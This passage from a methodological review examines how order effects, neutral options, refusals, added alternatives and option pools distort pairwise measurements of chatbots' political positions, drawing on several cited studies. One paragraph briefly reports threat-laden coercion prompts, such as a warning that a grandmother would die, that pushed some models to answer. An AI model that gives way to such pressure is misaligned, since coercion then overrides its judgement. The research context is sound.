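The order term can also change with the prompt. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by up to 15.8 percentage points when it restated its verdict freely. It leaned towards the last option by up to 12.9 points in a forced choice and up to 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. An order term estimated with one answer format therefore can't be used to correct answers given in another.

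The order term can be hard to estimate. In *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, Li (2025) added one to the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons of texts such as poems and advertising slogans. The scores kept rising together, although their order soon settled, and many of the estimated order terms were at the edge of the allowed range. This may be because Li chose the term that minimized or maximized the spread of the scores, rather than the one that made the answers most likely. A logistic regression can treat *d* as one more coefficient, but it still needs a penalty if the language model always picks the first option, because the estimate would otherwise be infinite.

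Li's main method estimates how often a model picks the worse of two texts. For GPT-4.1 mini on short poems, the estimated error rate was 15.5% when the better poem came first and 10.0% when it came second. Independent errors at those rates would change the winner in about 22% of pairs when the order was reversed, but the winner changed in 39%. Li's method assumes the same error rates for every pair. A likely explanation for the difference is that order effects are concentrated in close pairs, where they have little effect on the overall ranking. Each of three changes to the prompt also moved the estimates by more than a third on average.

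### Whether order effects express indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue in an appendix that order effects are a way for models to express indifference when they have to choose. They randomly sampled five pairs for which a model had no clear favourite across both orders. On such pairs, GPT-4o often answered "A" regardless of the order, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

In the main example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chose between a sum of money and a car. In both orders, it chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car. At $3,000 it answered "A" both times, so it took whichever option came first. They conclude that GPT-4o had a sensible preference and was indifferent when the two options were worth about the same.

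They also fitted their statistical model with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging treats picking A in both orders as a 50–50 answer, and it predicted held-out choices markedly better for a wide range of language models. They regard this as strong evidence that always picking A shows indifference between the two options.

Both results would be explained equally well by something simpler, a constant lean towards "A" in GPT-4o. Such a lean would decide close choices but not override strong preferences, as in the car example. Averaging would also improve the predictions, because it cancels a constant lean whatever its cause. The evidence shows that order effects are compatible with meaningful preferences, but it doesn't show that choosing "A" signals indifference.

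The same pattern appears in tasks that have a correct answer, where models are uncertain rather than indifferent. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) had models sort bank customers' questions and newsgroup posts into 20 categories, listed in two orders. The answer changed with the order more often when the model was less certain, and it mostly changed among the few categories that the model already ranked highest.

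Li's results are ambiguous in the same way. The estimated error rates were between 20% and 50% for paragraphs of meaningless words, and mostly below 20% for slogans, poems and academic abstracts. Models evidently rely more on position when there is little reason to prefer either text, but a constant lean toward the first or second option would also produce this pattern.

In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that models have no fixed way of answering when they are indifferent. They told models that a user had no preference between, for example, vivid and muted colours, and then asked which of two phone cases the user would choose. The models could correctly report that the user had no preference. But when the researchers changed the user's stated attitude to something unrelated, such as risk, the probability of picking a given option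 shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of the test cases, depending on the model. A fixed rule for indifference, such as always answering A, would not have produced these shifts. However, the models were answering for an imaginary user, and they might handle their own indifference differently.

#### Telling indifference from noise

A researcher could test the indifference reading directly in several ways:

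- Ask the same question repeatedly in each order at a normal temperature. Random noise should produce a mixture of letters in both orders, whereas a placeholder should produce the same letter nearly every time.
- Compare the two policies with other policies. If the model is indifferent between them, both should do about equally well against any third policy. If one does much better, the tie between them was probably an error.
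- Make one of the policies slightly better, as with the larger sum of money. This should end a tie that comes from indifference. If the model is answering at random, it will go on doing so.

These tests can't distinguish a constant lean toward one letter from the use of that letter to signal indifference, because both produce the same letter every time on close pairs. Telling them apart requires the probabilities of the two answers. For each pair, the order effect is half the difference between the log-odds of choosing a given option in the two orders. A constant lean should produce an effect about as large on lopsided pairs as on close ones, while a signal of indifference should appear mainly on close pairs.

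It would also help to offer a neutral answer and check whether models choose it on the pairs where the order had mattered. Without one, models differ in how they handle a tie. In one experiment in *On Psychology of AI* (2025), researchers asked three models to choose between two job candidates whose descriptions contained the same adjectives in a different order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time, because the candidates had the same characteristics. GPT-4o sometimes refused too, but it and Gemini 1.5 Flash stated no preference in at most 5% of cases.

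If the model is indifferent between the two options, scoring the pair as a 50–50 tie is correct. But if a constant lean toward the first or second option masks a weak preference, a tie leaves that preference out of the scores. This could matter because a political position may depend on many weak preferences that point the same way.

### Order effects in simulated voters

The most detailed evidence on political pairs comes from Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's work with simulated voters. A slightly earlier paper, *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024) by Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo, also used language models to predict voters' pairwise choices, partly to improve estimates of what a whole population wants.

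Fuentes-Jofre and Candia took 20 policy choices from each of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. The French and Brazilian choices came from online platforms during the 2022 presidential elections, and the Chilean ones from a similar platform with policy proposals from 2019. For each choice, they gave a language model the two proposals in the local language and the person's age (or age group), sex and place on a left-right scale. The model had to answer "A" or "B" as that person.

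Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested the effect of order on three open-weight models at temperature zero. They ran every choice in both orders, then repeated the experiment without the person's place on the left-right scale. The table gives the share of choices that changed when they reversed the order.

| Model | Left-right position in the prompt | Chile | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | yes | 22.1% | 21.2% | 28.4% |
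| Gemma 4 12B | no | 16.6% | 12.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 31.1% | 24.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 31.2% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | yes | 21.4% | 22.1% | 23.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | no | 22.0% | 25.9% | 30.2% |

Reversing the order of the options changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices. Variation between identical runs is unlikely to explain much of this. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model at temperature zero, 11 of 1,991 answers differed when the researchers repeated the same questions.

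Order sensitivity also depended on whether the prompt included the person's political position. Without it, Gemma was less sensitive to order in all three countries, while Ministral was more sensitive, though only slightly in Chile.

The models were simulating voters, so the results don't show the political positions of Gemma, Qwen or Ministral. A model's answers might also be more consistent when it gives its own preference than when it guesses a stranger's views from three facts. But the results show that order effects can be large in ordinary policy choices, even when the answers are deterministic.

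#### Whether the bias was constant

The French and Brazilian figures make it possible to check whether a single order term would have been enough. A choice changes only if the model gives the same letter in both orders, so the flip rate and the overall share of "A" answers can be used to calculate how often the model answered "A" both times and how often it answered "B" both times.

When the prompt for Brazil included the political position, Gemma answered "A" both times in 27.8% of choices and "B" both times in only 0.6%. Without the political position, Ministral showed the opposite pattern, answering "B" twice in 28.8% of choices and "A" twice in 1.4%. An order term with a constant sign fits both cases, but it doesn't fit Ministral in France with the political position included, where the model answered "A" twice in 9.2% of choices and "B" twice in 12.9%. A single order term would be close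 to zero there, even though the order changed more than a fifth of the choices.

#### Labelling the ends of the left-right scale

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia added the labels "extreme left" and "extreme right" after Qwen3-32B misread the bare numbers in Chile. They tested the labels only on that model. The labels also affected how much the order of the options mattered.

Averaged over both orders, the labels changed 28.1% of the choices in Chile, 20.5% in France and 22.4% in Brazil. Agreement with the real people's choices rose by only 4.2, 3.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The French and Brazilian gains reversed with the order:

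| Country | Change in agreement, original order | Change in agreement, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | +5.0 points | +3.4 points |
| France | +12.1 points | −6.0 points |
| Brazil | +13.2 points | −5.8 points |

The French and Brazilian data files list the person's chosen proposal first. In the original order, "A" therefore always matched the person's choice, and a stronger lean towards "A" looked like better imitation. In the reversed order, the same lean lowered the agreement. Using only the original order would have made the gain look about four times too large.

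The labels also made Qwen more sensitive to order in France and Brazil. Reversing the order changed 37.5% of its choices in France, up from 24.1% without the labels, and 43.1% in Brazil, up from 26.3%. In Chile the share fell from 31.1% to 25.5%. A clearer prompt can therefore help a model apply a political scale correctly and still make its choices less stable.

Earlier questions can also affect a chatbot's answers. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia showed a small Qwen model its own previous choices, 18.4% of its answers changed and agreement with the real people fell from 52.9% to 49.0%. Asking about each pair in a separate conversation is safer.

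### What a study should report

A study of a chatbot's political position should report the flip rate, how often the choice changes when the order is reversed, for each pair, because an overall rate can hide important differences. A switch between two similar tax plans matters little, but a model that switches between abolishing and expanding the death penalty has given no usable answer on that issue. Since policy choices have no correct answer, Didenko and colleagues recommend the flip rate as one of three checks. The others are whether the model picks the first and second options about equally often over both orders, and how consistently it chooses by an option's place in the pair.

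Their own study shows the risk of skipping these checks. It measured cultural values with a fixed order, after a pilot found no substantial order effects, but there is no record of the pilot's size or the models tested. The answer that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 questions where they could identify it automatically, so a model that tended to pick the second option would have looked more secular or more liberal. Most models answered each question 30 times at temperature zero, and some of those runs could have used the reversed order without increasing the total. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which splitting six samples between the two orders, instead of using one order for all six, raised the agreement between GPT-4's judgments and a benchmark from 60.9% to 62.5%.

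Studies should report each model's order term with its margin of error and the prompt that produced it. They should also compare the term with the gaps between the policies' scores, as the hotel example showed. If the term is near zero but the flip rate is high, the bias probably varies from pair to pair, and a single correction won't remove it.

Finally, the study should estimate the political position separately for each order, because the flip rate doesn't show how much the final result depends on order. With the unlabelled scale, Qwen changed 31.1% of its choices in Chile, but the correlation between its estimates and the real left-right divide hardly changed, from −0.44 to −0.47. In Brazil it changed fewer choices, 26.3%, but the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.04.

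Reusens and colleagues estimate that Llama would pay HK$511 for a harbour view with the options in one order and HK$193 in the other, while Gemini would pay HK$264 and HK$241. These estimates already allow for a constant order term, so some of the difference between orders may come from a bias that varies between pairs, and some from having only 240 choices.

On a political scale, a test for order bias should put the more left-wing policy first in every pair, then reverse all the pairs. If the left-wing policy instead comes first in a random half of the pairs, a tendency to choose "A" will mostly cancel out within each set of answers, and the estimates from the two orders may agree even though the bias is strong. If a model scores −2 in one order and +1 in the other, the average of −0.5 describes a moderate position that neither set of answers supports.

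## Experiments on which options are offered

Counterbalancing removes much of the effect of order, but it doesn't test whether the result depends on which options are offered. A chatbot's measured position may change if researchers let it answer "no preference", show it a third policy beside the first two, or draw the pairs from a different list of policies.

### Allowing a neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether this ranking depended on the forced choice.

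In one experiment, GPT-4o rated how strongly it preferred saving the life of a person from one country to saving a person from another. One version of the question offered five answers, from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", with "no preference" in the middle. The other version left out the middle answer. The experiment used the same 11 countries as the original study, which make 55 pairs, and presented each pair in both orders, three times each, at temperature 1.

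On the four-point scale, some countries scored clearly higher than others. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50 out of a possible 1. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias came largely from how the question was asked, and that models construct such answers in response to a particular format.

Mazeika and colleagues' view of order effects suggests a partial defence of the forced choice. If GPT-4o had been indifferent, its forced answers should have cancelled out over the two orders, and the countries should have tied. Khan and colleagues used both orders on the four-point scale too, and the countries didn't tie. GPT-4o therefore seems to have had a lean that appeared only when it could not answer neutrally. A voter can likewise claim to have no preference between two candidates and still pick the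 same one whenever someone insists. The neutral answer doesn't prove that there was no lean, since GPT-4o may have learned in training that "no preference" is the acceptable answer to a question about whose life matters more.

The experiment covers one model from 2024 and one question, which is not about policy. Models may give fewer neutral answers about policies, because there is no norm that all policies are equally good. The effect of a neutral option also varies between subjects, and it was small in the earlier tests of social bias. In another of Khan and colleagues' experiments, five models rated job applicants' cover letters on scales with four, five or six points. The choice of scale had a statistically significant effect on five of six cultural dimensions, but the average ratings differed little (a standard deviation of at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1).

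Mahajan and colleagues tested whether neutral answers help or harm a ranking. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set these values against each other. The abstract comparisons agreed better with the forced choices in the dilemmas when the models could answer neutrally and the researchers excluded the neutral answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that some forced answers about values are arbitrary and don't reflect real priorities.

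When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers remained. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. If a model answers neutrally on 90% of them, only 12 comparisons remain, but linking all 16 values takes at least 15.

A study of policies could avoid this by first allowing a neutral answer, then forcing a choice on the pairs where the model answered neutrally. The researcher would report the model's position with and without the forced answers. If the two positions agree, the forced choices did little to distort the result.

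### Refusals as missing data

A model can also decline to choose even when the prompt offers no neutral answer. *PRISM a methodology for auditing biases in large language models* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2024) describes how the direct questions researchers used in 2023 stopped working on newer models because those models had stronger safeguards.

Leaving refusals out is harmless only if they are unrelated to what the model would have chosen. That is unlikely, because developers train models to be careful about particular subjects.

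Whether a model refuses can also depend on which answer it would have given. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing proposal on abortion. If it always answered, it would pick the left-wing proposal 60 times and the right-wing one 40 times. But it refuses 30 of the 40 times it would have picked the right-wing proposal.

| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Share for the left-wing proposal |
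|---|---|
| Leave them out | 86% |
| Count each as half a vote for each proposal | 75% |
| Count them all for the right-wing proposal | 60% |
| Count them all for the left-wing proposal | 90% |

The true share is 60%, but the researcher cannot tell which row is right. The true share must lie in the range set by the last two rows, 60% to 90%. Estimating the political position at both extremes would show how much the refusals could affect the result.

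Half-votes also make preferences look weaker. Suppose a model would pick the left-wing proposal on abortion 90% of the time but refuses 60% of the time, whichever proposal it favours. With half-votes, the left-wing proposal gets 66%, and the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0.7. If the same model never refuses on taxes and picks the left-wing proposal 75% of the time, its log-odds on taxes are 1.1. The model then looks more committed on taxes than on abortion, when it is actually less committed. Half-votes therefore pull a model towards the centre on the subjects where its developer has been most cautious.

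Chawla and colleagues include a term *α*, the probability of a random pick, in their model to address this problem. Fitting *α* along with the scores can recover the 90% in the example, but only if the refusal rate is about the same for every pair. When refusals cluster on abortion, a single *α* is too low for the abortion pairs and too high for the rest. A researcher who has recorded the refusals can estimate a separate rate for each issue.

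Some answers that don't pick an option also lean politically. Röttger and colleagues read 100 answers in which models had not picked one of the options offered. The model argued for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22, and refused outright in only 6. A program that counts every such answer as half a vote for each side would treat the 22 one-sided answers as neutral.

### Forced and open answers to the Political Compass

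Röttger and colleagues were early to warn that the permitted answers can change a political result. They found 12 earlier papers that gave the Political Compass Test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force one of the test's four answers. The effect of such prompts varied a lot between models. Mistral 7B complied with all four prompts that Röttger and colleagues tried, including one with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Two versions of GPT-4 almost never complied. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt added threats.

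Röttger and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write short texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on the same propositions. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in its writing. Mistral did the same for 23. On the test's economic scale, about two-thirds of these changes were towards the right, and on its social scale most were towards the libertarian end.

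Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, which makes a purely political explanation doubtful. Röttger and colleagues note that the models generally tended to disagree in open answers. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 texts by hand and found that 79% disagreed with the proposition. Pairwise questions should avoid this distortion.

Later work supports the direction of the lean more than its size. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) built a measure based on political science theory and collected 88,110 responses from 11 models under many different prompts. They found that the Political Compass exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. Their own measurements were often unstable, but models trained to follow instructions generally scored further left than models without that training.

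*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) continues to use the Political Compass, partly because David Rozado had found that models lean the same way on a range of political questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues likewise found that both of their models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings of the question, although the models' positions within it varied by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. But if all the questionnaires force a choice from a fixed list of answers, they could share the same distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

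### Adding a third option

The Bradley-Terry model is the two-option case of a more general rule, the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each option *i* has a positive strength *v<sub>i</sub>*, and the probability of choosing it from a set *S* is its share of the total strength:

P(*i* from *S*) = *v<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j* in *S*</sub> *v<sub>j</sub>*

Luce's axiom gives the Bradley-Terry formula when the set has two options and *v<sub>i</sub>* = *e*<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup>. It also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds between two options don't depend on what else is in the set.

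Near-identical proposals are the standard problem for Luce's axiom. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to pick a carbon tax or a border wall, and a researcher adds a "carbon levy" that differs from the carbon tax only in its name. Under the axiom, all three options have equal strength, so each gets a third of the choices. But a chatbot that treats the tax and the levy as one policy would still choose the wall half the time.

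| | Border wall | Carbon tax | Carbon levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall and tax only | 50% | 50% | – |
| All three, under Luce's axiom | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| All three, if the tax and levy count as one policy | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Both chatbots would split 50–50 on every pair, so pairwise questions can't tell them apart. Pairwise choices that violate the product rule for odds would show that Luce's axiom is false, since the axiom also implies that rule. But even choices that fit the rule perfectly don't show what happens when a third option is added.

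To test whether a third option changes a chatbot's preference between two policies, a researcher has to offer the two policies with and without it and compare the odds of the chatbot choosing one over the other. The researcher also has to show each pair in both orders and each set of three in all six, or an order effect could look like an effect of the third option. Repeating both versions shows how much the odds vary by chance. The third option can be a copy of one policy, to test whether similar options share support, or something obviously irrelevant, to test whether a longer list alone changes the answer.

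#### Recent experiments

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran almost exactly this design on Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The tasks included sorting bank customers' questions by topic. The researchers took the right answer and the strongest wrong answer, added a third option and measured the change in the log-odds between the first two. They ran each set of options twice so they could subtract the random variation between runs.

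Every kind of added option moved the odds. In the two main data sets, the typical shift in log-odds ranged from 0.20 for an irrelevant option (enough to turn a 50% chance into 55%) to 0.52 for a paraphrase of the wrong answer (enough to turn 50% into 63%). The irrelevant option had an effect even though it never got more than 0.1% of the probability. Longer lists had larger effects, with a typical shift of about 1 at 255 options.

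Adding the paraphrase had much the same effect as adding the carbon levy. The probability of the right answer fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 49%. Almost all of the paraphrase's probability came from the wording it copied. The paraphrase got about a third of the two wordings' combined probability, less than the half one would expect if the model had treated them as equivalent.

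Jev is not a chatbot and its questions had correct answers, so these effects may differ in size for political choices. The results for a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, are more concerning. When the prompt listed all the options, as a political test would, a third option typically moved the model's log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10. Larger models might shift less.

There is less evidence on decoys in language models. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the original two but not clearly worse than the other. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two classic findings about people. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy makes the option that is clearly better than it more popular. In the compromise effect, one of the original options gains support because a third option makes it look like a middle course. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026)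 cites work by Itzhak and colleagues that found the attraction effect in models trained to follow instructions. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports a similar result from a small simulation in which a language model chose routes for travellers. Adding a bad road that hardly anyone took shifted traffic towards the road that was better than it. Rajput and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Jev, where an option similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer.

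The compromise effect would matter most for politics. Suppose a chatbot is split between top income tax rates of 30% and 40%, and adding a 60% option makes it favour 40%. Its apparent ideal point has moved left, although the 30% and 40% options are unchanged. A researcher could therefore make a chatbot appear more left-wing or right-wing by adding options at one end of the list.

Pairwise tests avoid this problem because the model is never shown a third option, at least if each pair has its own conversation. However, their results may not predict what a chatbot does when a user lists five parties and asks which is best. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of another model that picks from lists, used Luce's axiom to combine the model's pairwise odds and predict its choices from longer lists. The predicted probability of the correct option was off by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. In 22% to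 38% of the cases where the model chose wrongly from a longer list, the correct option had beaten every rival in pairs.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested shopping decisions with pairs of products and, as a check, with 20 sets of three. Ratings and prices mattered in both versions, which supports the main result about what drives the choices. But using sets of three is not enough by itself to show whether the odds between the same two products stayed the same when a third was added. The sets of three also had their own order effects. Being listed first lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model.

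### The option pool

In a pairwise test, adding a carbon levy doesn't change how often the model picks a carbon tax over other options, because each pair is a separate question. But if both are in the option pool, climate policy counts twice when the researcher turns the scores into a political position. The choice of pool can affect the result as much as the model's answers do.

The simplest case is a pool of two candidates, one at −2 and one at +2 on a left-right scale. In the spatial model described earlier, the gap between their scores is −8*bx*. This gap is 4 for the moderate chooser (*x* = −0.5, *b* = 1), the radical (*x* = −2, *b* = 0.25) and a very decisive near-centrist (*x* = −0.1, *b* = 5). All three pick the left-wing candidate 98% of the time, so repeating the question can't tell them apart.

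Most American elections offer one Democrat and one Republican, so a chatbot's votes in them can show which side it favours but little about how far it is from the centre. Adding a third candidate, a centrist at 0, would help, even if the researcher only shows two candidates at once. The moderate picks the centrist over the left-wing candidate 88% of the time, and the radical only 27% of the time.

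#### Extremity, wording and issue mix

A pool of proposals can also be lopsided. Suppose its left-wing proposals are all at −1 and its right-wing ones are all at +2. A chooser exactly in the centre, with *b* = 1, would pick the left-wing proposal 95% of the time because it is closer. A researcher who counted only left-wing and right-wing choices would report a strong left-wing bias. The regression on the proposals' positions corrects for this only if those positions are accurate.

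Wording can unintentionally make a pool of proposals lopsided. "Expand background checks for gun buyers" and "abolish all restrictions on gun ownership" are on opposite sides of the same issue, but the second is much further from the centre. Researchers can reduce this risk by having people from different parties write the proposals, and by checking with voters or experts that the two sides are about equally far from the centre.

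The mix of issues affects a model's average position when the model is more left-wing on some issues than on others. The model in the earlier example has an ideal point of −2 on climate policy and +2 on policing. Its average position is −0.67 with 100 climate proposals and 50 policing proposals, and +0.67 with the numbers reversed. Some real models also have mixed positions. Khan and colleagues cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that two early OpenAI models with mostly liberal opinions were notably conservative on religion.

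When researchers use principal components to find the main axis, the mix of issues affects the axis as well as the average. An issue with many proposals contributes more to the differences between choosers, so the axis tends to reflect that issue. Researchers could therefore label the axis "left-right" in two studies even though it mostly measures economic policy in one and immigration in the other.

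How much the options differ also affects how stable the results are. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of 50 outcomes, either without a context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across these conditions, the broad order of the categories stayed much the same, but the order within categories changed substantially. The rates at which the models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A ranking of outcomes from very different categories can therefore look more stable than a ranking of similar policies.

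#### Testing dependence on the pool

Removing a policy from the pool can change the gaps between the others if the choices break the product rule. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, those gaps would change only by chance. In the earlier example, a language model picked the carbon tax over a higher minimum wage 60% of the time and the minimum wage over a border wall 80% of the time. Suppose it also picks the carbon tax over the wall 95% of the time. With only the first two policies in the pool, the gap between them is 0.41. Adding the wall raises the gap to 0.59, which implies that the carbon tax beats the minimum wage 64% of the time, even though the language model still picks it 60% of the time.

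Resampling the options measures how much the estimated position depends on the particular proposals in the pool. The researcher draws a new pool at random from the existing one, with replacement, so that some proposals appear more than once and others not at all, then estimates the position again. A wider spread of estimates over many such draws means a greater dependence.

Resampling whole issues is better than resampling single proposals, because proposals on the same issue tend to get similar answers. Suppose a pool has 10 issues with 15 proposals each, and the model's leanings on two proposals from the same issue correlate at 0.5. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 150 proposals then contain only as much information about the average position as 19 independent ones. Resampling issues still can't reveal a slant that runs through the whole pool, such as milder wording on one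 side, which requires a second pool by different writers to detect.

Two pools can be compared if they share some proposals, called anchors. Suppose two anchors score 1 and 3 in the first pool and 0 and 2 in the second. Adding 1 to every score in the second pool puts both pools on the same scale. If the anchors instead score 0 and 4 in the second pool, the gap between them has doubled. Either the model was more decisive in that test, or its choices don't fit a single scale. Using more anchors, some moderate and some extreme, would help distinguish these explanations. Choosing anchors on which legislators or voters have already taken positions would also help compare the model with them.

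The hardest test is to predict choices on an issue that the researcher left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman's high accuracy on policies came from an easier test. They held out pairs of policies rather than whole issues, so the fitting procedure had already scored both policies in each pair from their comparisons with others. To hold out immigration, for example, a researcher would estimate the model's ideal point and decisiveness from all the other issues, then use only the immigration proposals' known positions to predict its choices between them.

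Khan and colleagues ran a related test on culture. They grouped countries by their scores on some of six cultural dimensions and compared the result with the grouping based on all six. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance, both for surveys of real people and for models answering as people from those countries. The match improved with more dimensions, but partly because the two groupings then shared most of their data.

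People's opinions on one issue only imperfectly predict their opinions on another, so a fair standard for a chatbot is how well the same method predicts voters' choices. If a chatbot's position on other issues predicts its immigration choices about as well as a typical voter's position predicts that voter's choices, the left-right scale describes the chatbot about as well as it describes people. If the predictions are no better than chance, the researcher should report a separate position for each issue.

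## What agreement with an outside benchmark has to show

Predicting a model's choices on a held-out issue still only compares its forced choices with each other. An outside benchmark adds a different kind of evidence, such as legislators' votes or readers' ratings of the model's writing. Agreement with the benchmark needs careful interpretation, since a shared flaw can make two measures agree and noise in one can make them disagree.

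### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) set out a standard that psychologists still use. It argues that every test score reflects both the intended trait and the method of measurement, so two tests can correlate because they share either one. To separate the two, researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations.

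For chatbots, the traits could be economic position, social position and a tendency to reject change. The last is included because it can be mistaken for a political position. If most proposals in a questionnaire are left-wing changes to the law, a model that rejects everything will look right-wing. This is a realistic worry, since *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found two models that rejected most Swiss referendum proposals, both progressive and conservative.

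The methods could be forced pairs, a questionnaire, and rated open answers. To measure the tendency to reject change, the researcher would use forced pairs that set the current law against a change, with as many left-wing changes as right-wing ones. In the questionnaire, the researcher would count how many changes the model rejects from a similarly balanced list. For the open answers, readers would judge how strongly each one favours keeping the current law.

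Three traits, each measured by three methods, give nine measures and 36 correlations between them. The table shows invented values that the forced-pair measures might have across a set of models if they worked as intended. Figures in brackets are reliabilities, and figures in bold are correlations between different methods' measures of the same trait.

| | Economic, forced pairs | Social, forced pairs | Rejects change, forced pairs |
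|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, forced pairs | (0.90) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Social, forced pairs | 0.40 | (0.90) | 0.15 |
| Rejects change, forced pairs | 0.10 | 0.15 | (0.85) |
| Economic, questionnaire | **0.70** | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Social, questionnaire | 0.30 | **0.65** | 0.10 |
| Rejects change, questionnaire | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.60** |
| Economic, open answers | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Social, open answers | 0.30 | **0.55** | 0.10 |
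| Rejects change, open answers | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.50** |

The bold figures have to be well above zero, which is convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires three more things:

- Each bold figure must be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Here 0.70 for economic position beats 0.35 and 0.30.
- It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, such as the 0.40 between economic and social position in forced pairs. Campbell and Fiske thought that most tests of individual differences failed this.
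- The traits should be related in the same pattern whatever the method. In the table, economic and social position always go together more than either goes with rejecting change.

The correlation between economic and social positions should be low but doesn't have to be zero, since the two often go together in people. A correlation of 0.40 is no cause for alarm. At 0.85, close to the reliabilities, the forced pairs would barely distinguish the two, and the researcher should report a single position. If economic position in the questionnaire correlated at 0.75 with rejecting change, the economic scale might mostly measure reluctance to change anything.

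Whether that reluctance is a nuisance depends on the purpose. Campbell and Fiske noted that a habit of answering that one tester wants to remove may be the trait that another wants to measure. Reluctance to change the law is conservative in the literal sense, so the researcher has to decide in advance whether to count it as part of the political position. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a framework by Wallach and colleagues that makes this a separate step, in which researchers explicitly define a loose background concept before designing a test of it.

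### How strong method effects can be

Campbell and Fiske's own examples were discouraging. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. Someone who saw only the first correlation might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

When two benchmarks rank language models alike, the agreement can also reflect a shared format. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether similar rankings came from being meant to measure the same concept or from sharing a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by a language model. Sharing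 a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped the formats into two, those scored by a language model and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

Some benchmarks also seemed to measure the wrong concept. In BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, one question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks.

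Format can matter even within one survey. Khan and colleagues gave five models questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of text. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries' real answers.

Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as two ends of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. A repeat of the same forced pairs is at the reliability end, a second fixed-answer quiz is somewhere in the middle, and readers' ratings of open answers are closer to the validity end. A correlation of 0.7 between forced pairs and readers' ratings is therefore stronger evidence of validity than the same correlation between two quizzes.

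### The reliability ceiling

Random error limits how strongly two measures can correlate. On average, the observed correlation is

*r*<sub>observed</sub> = *r*<sub>true</sub> × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

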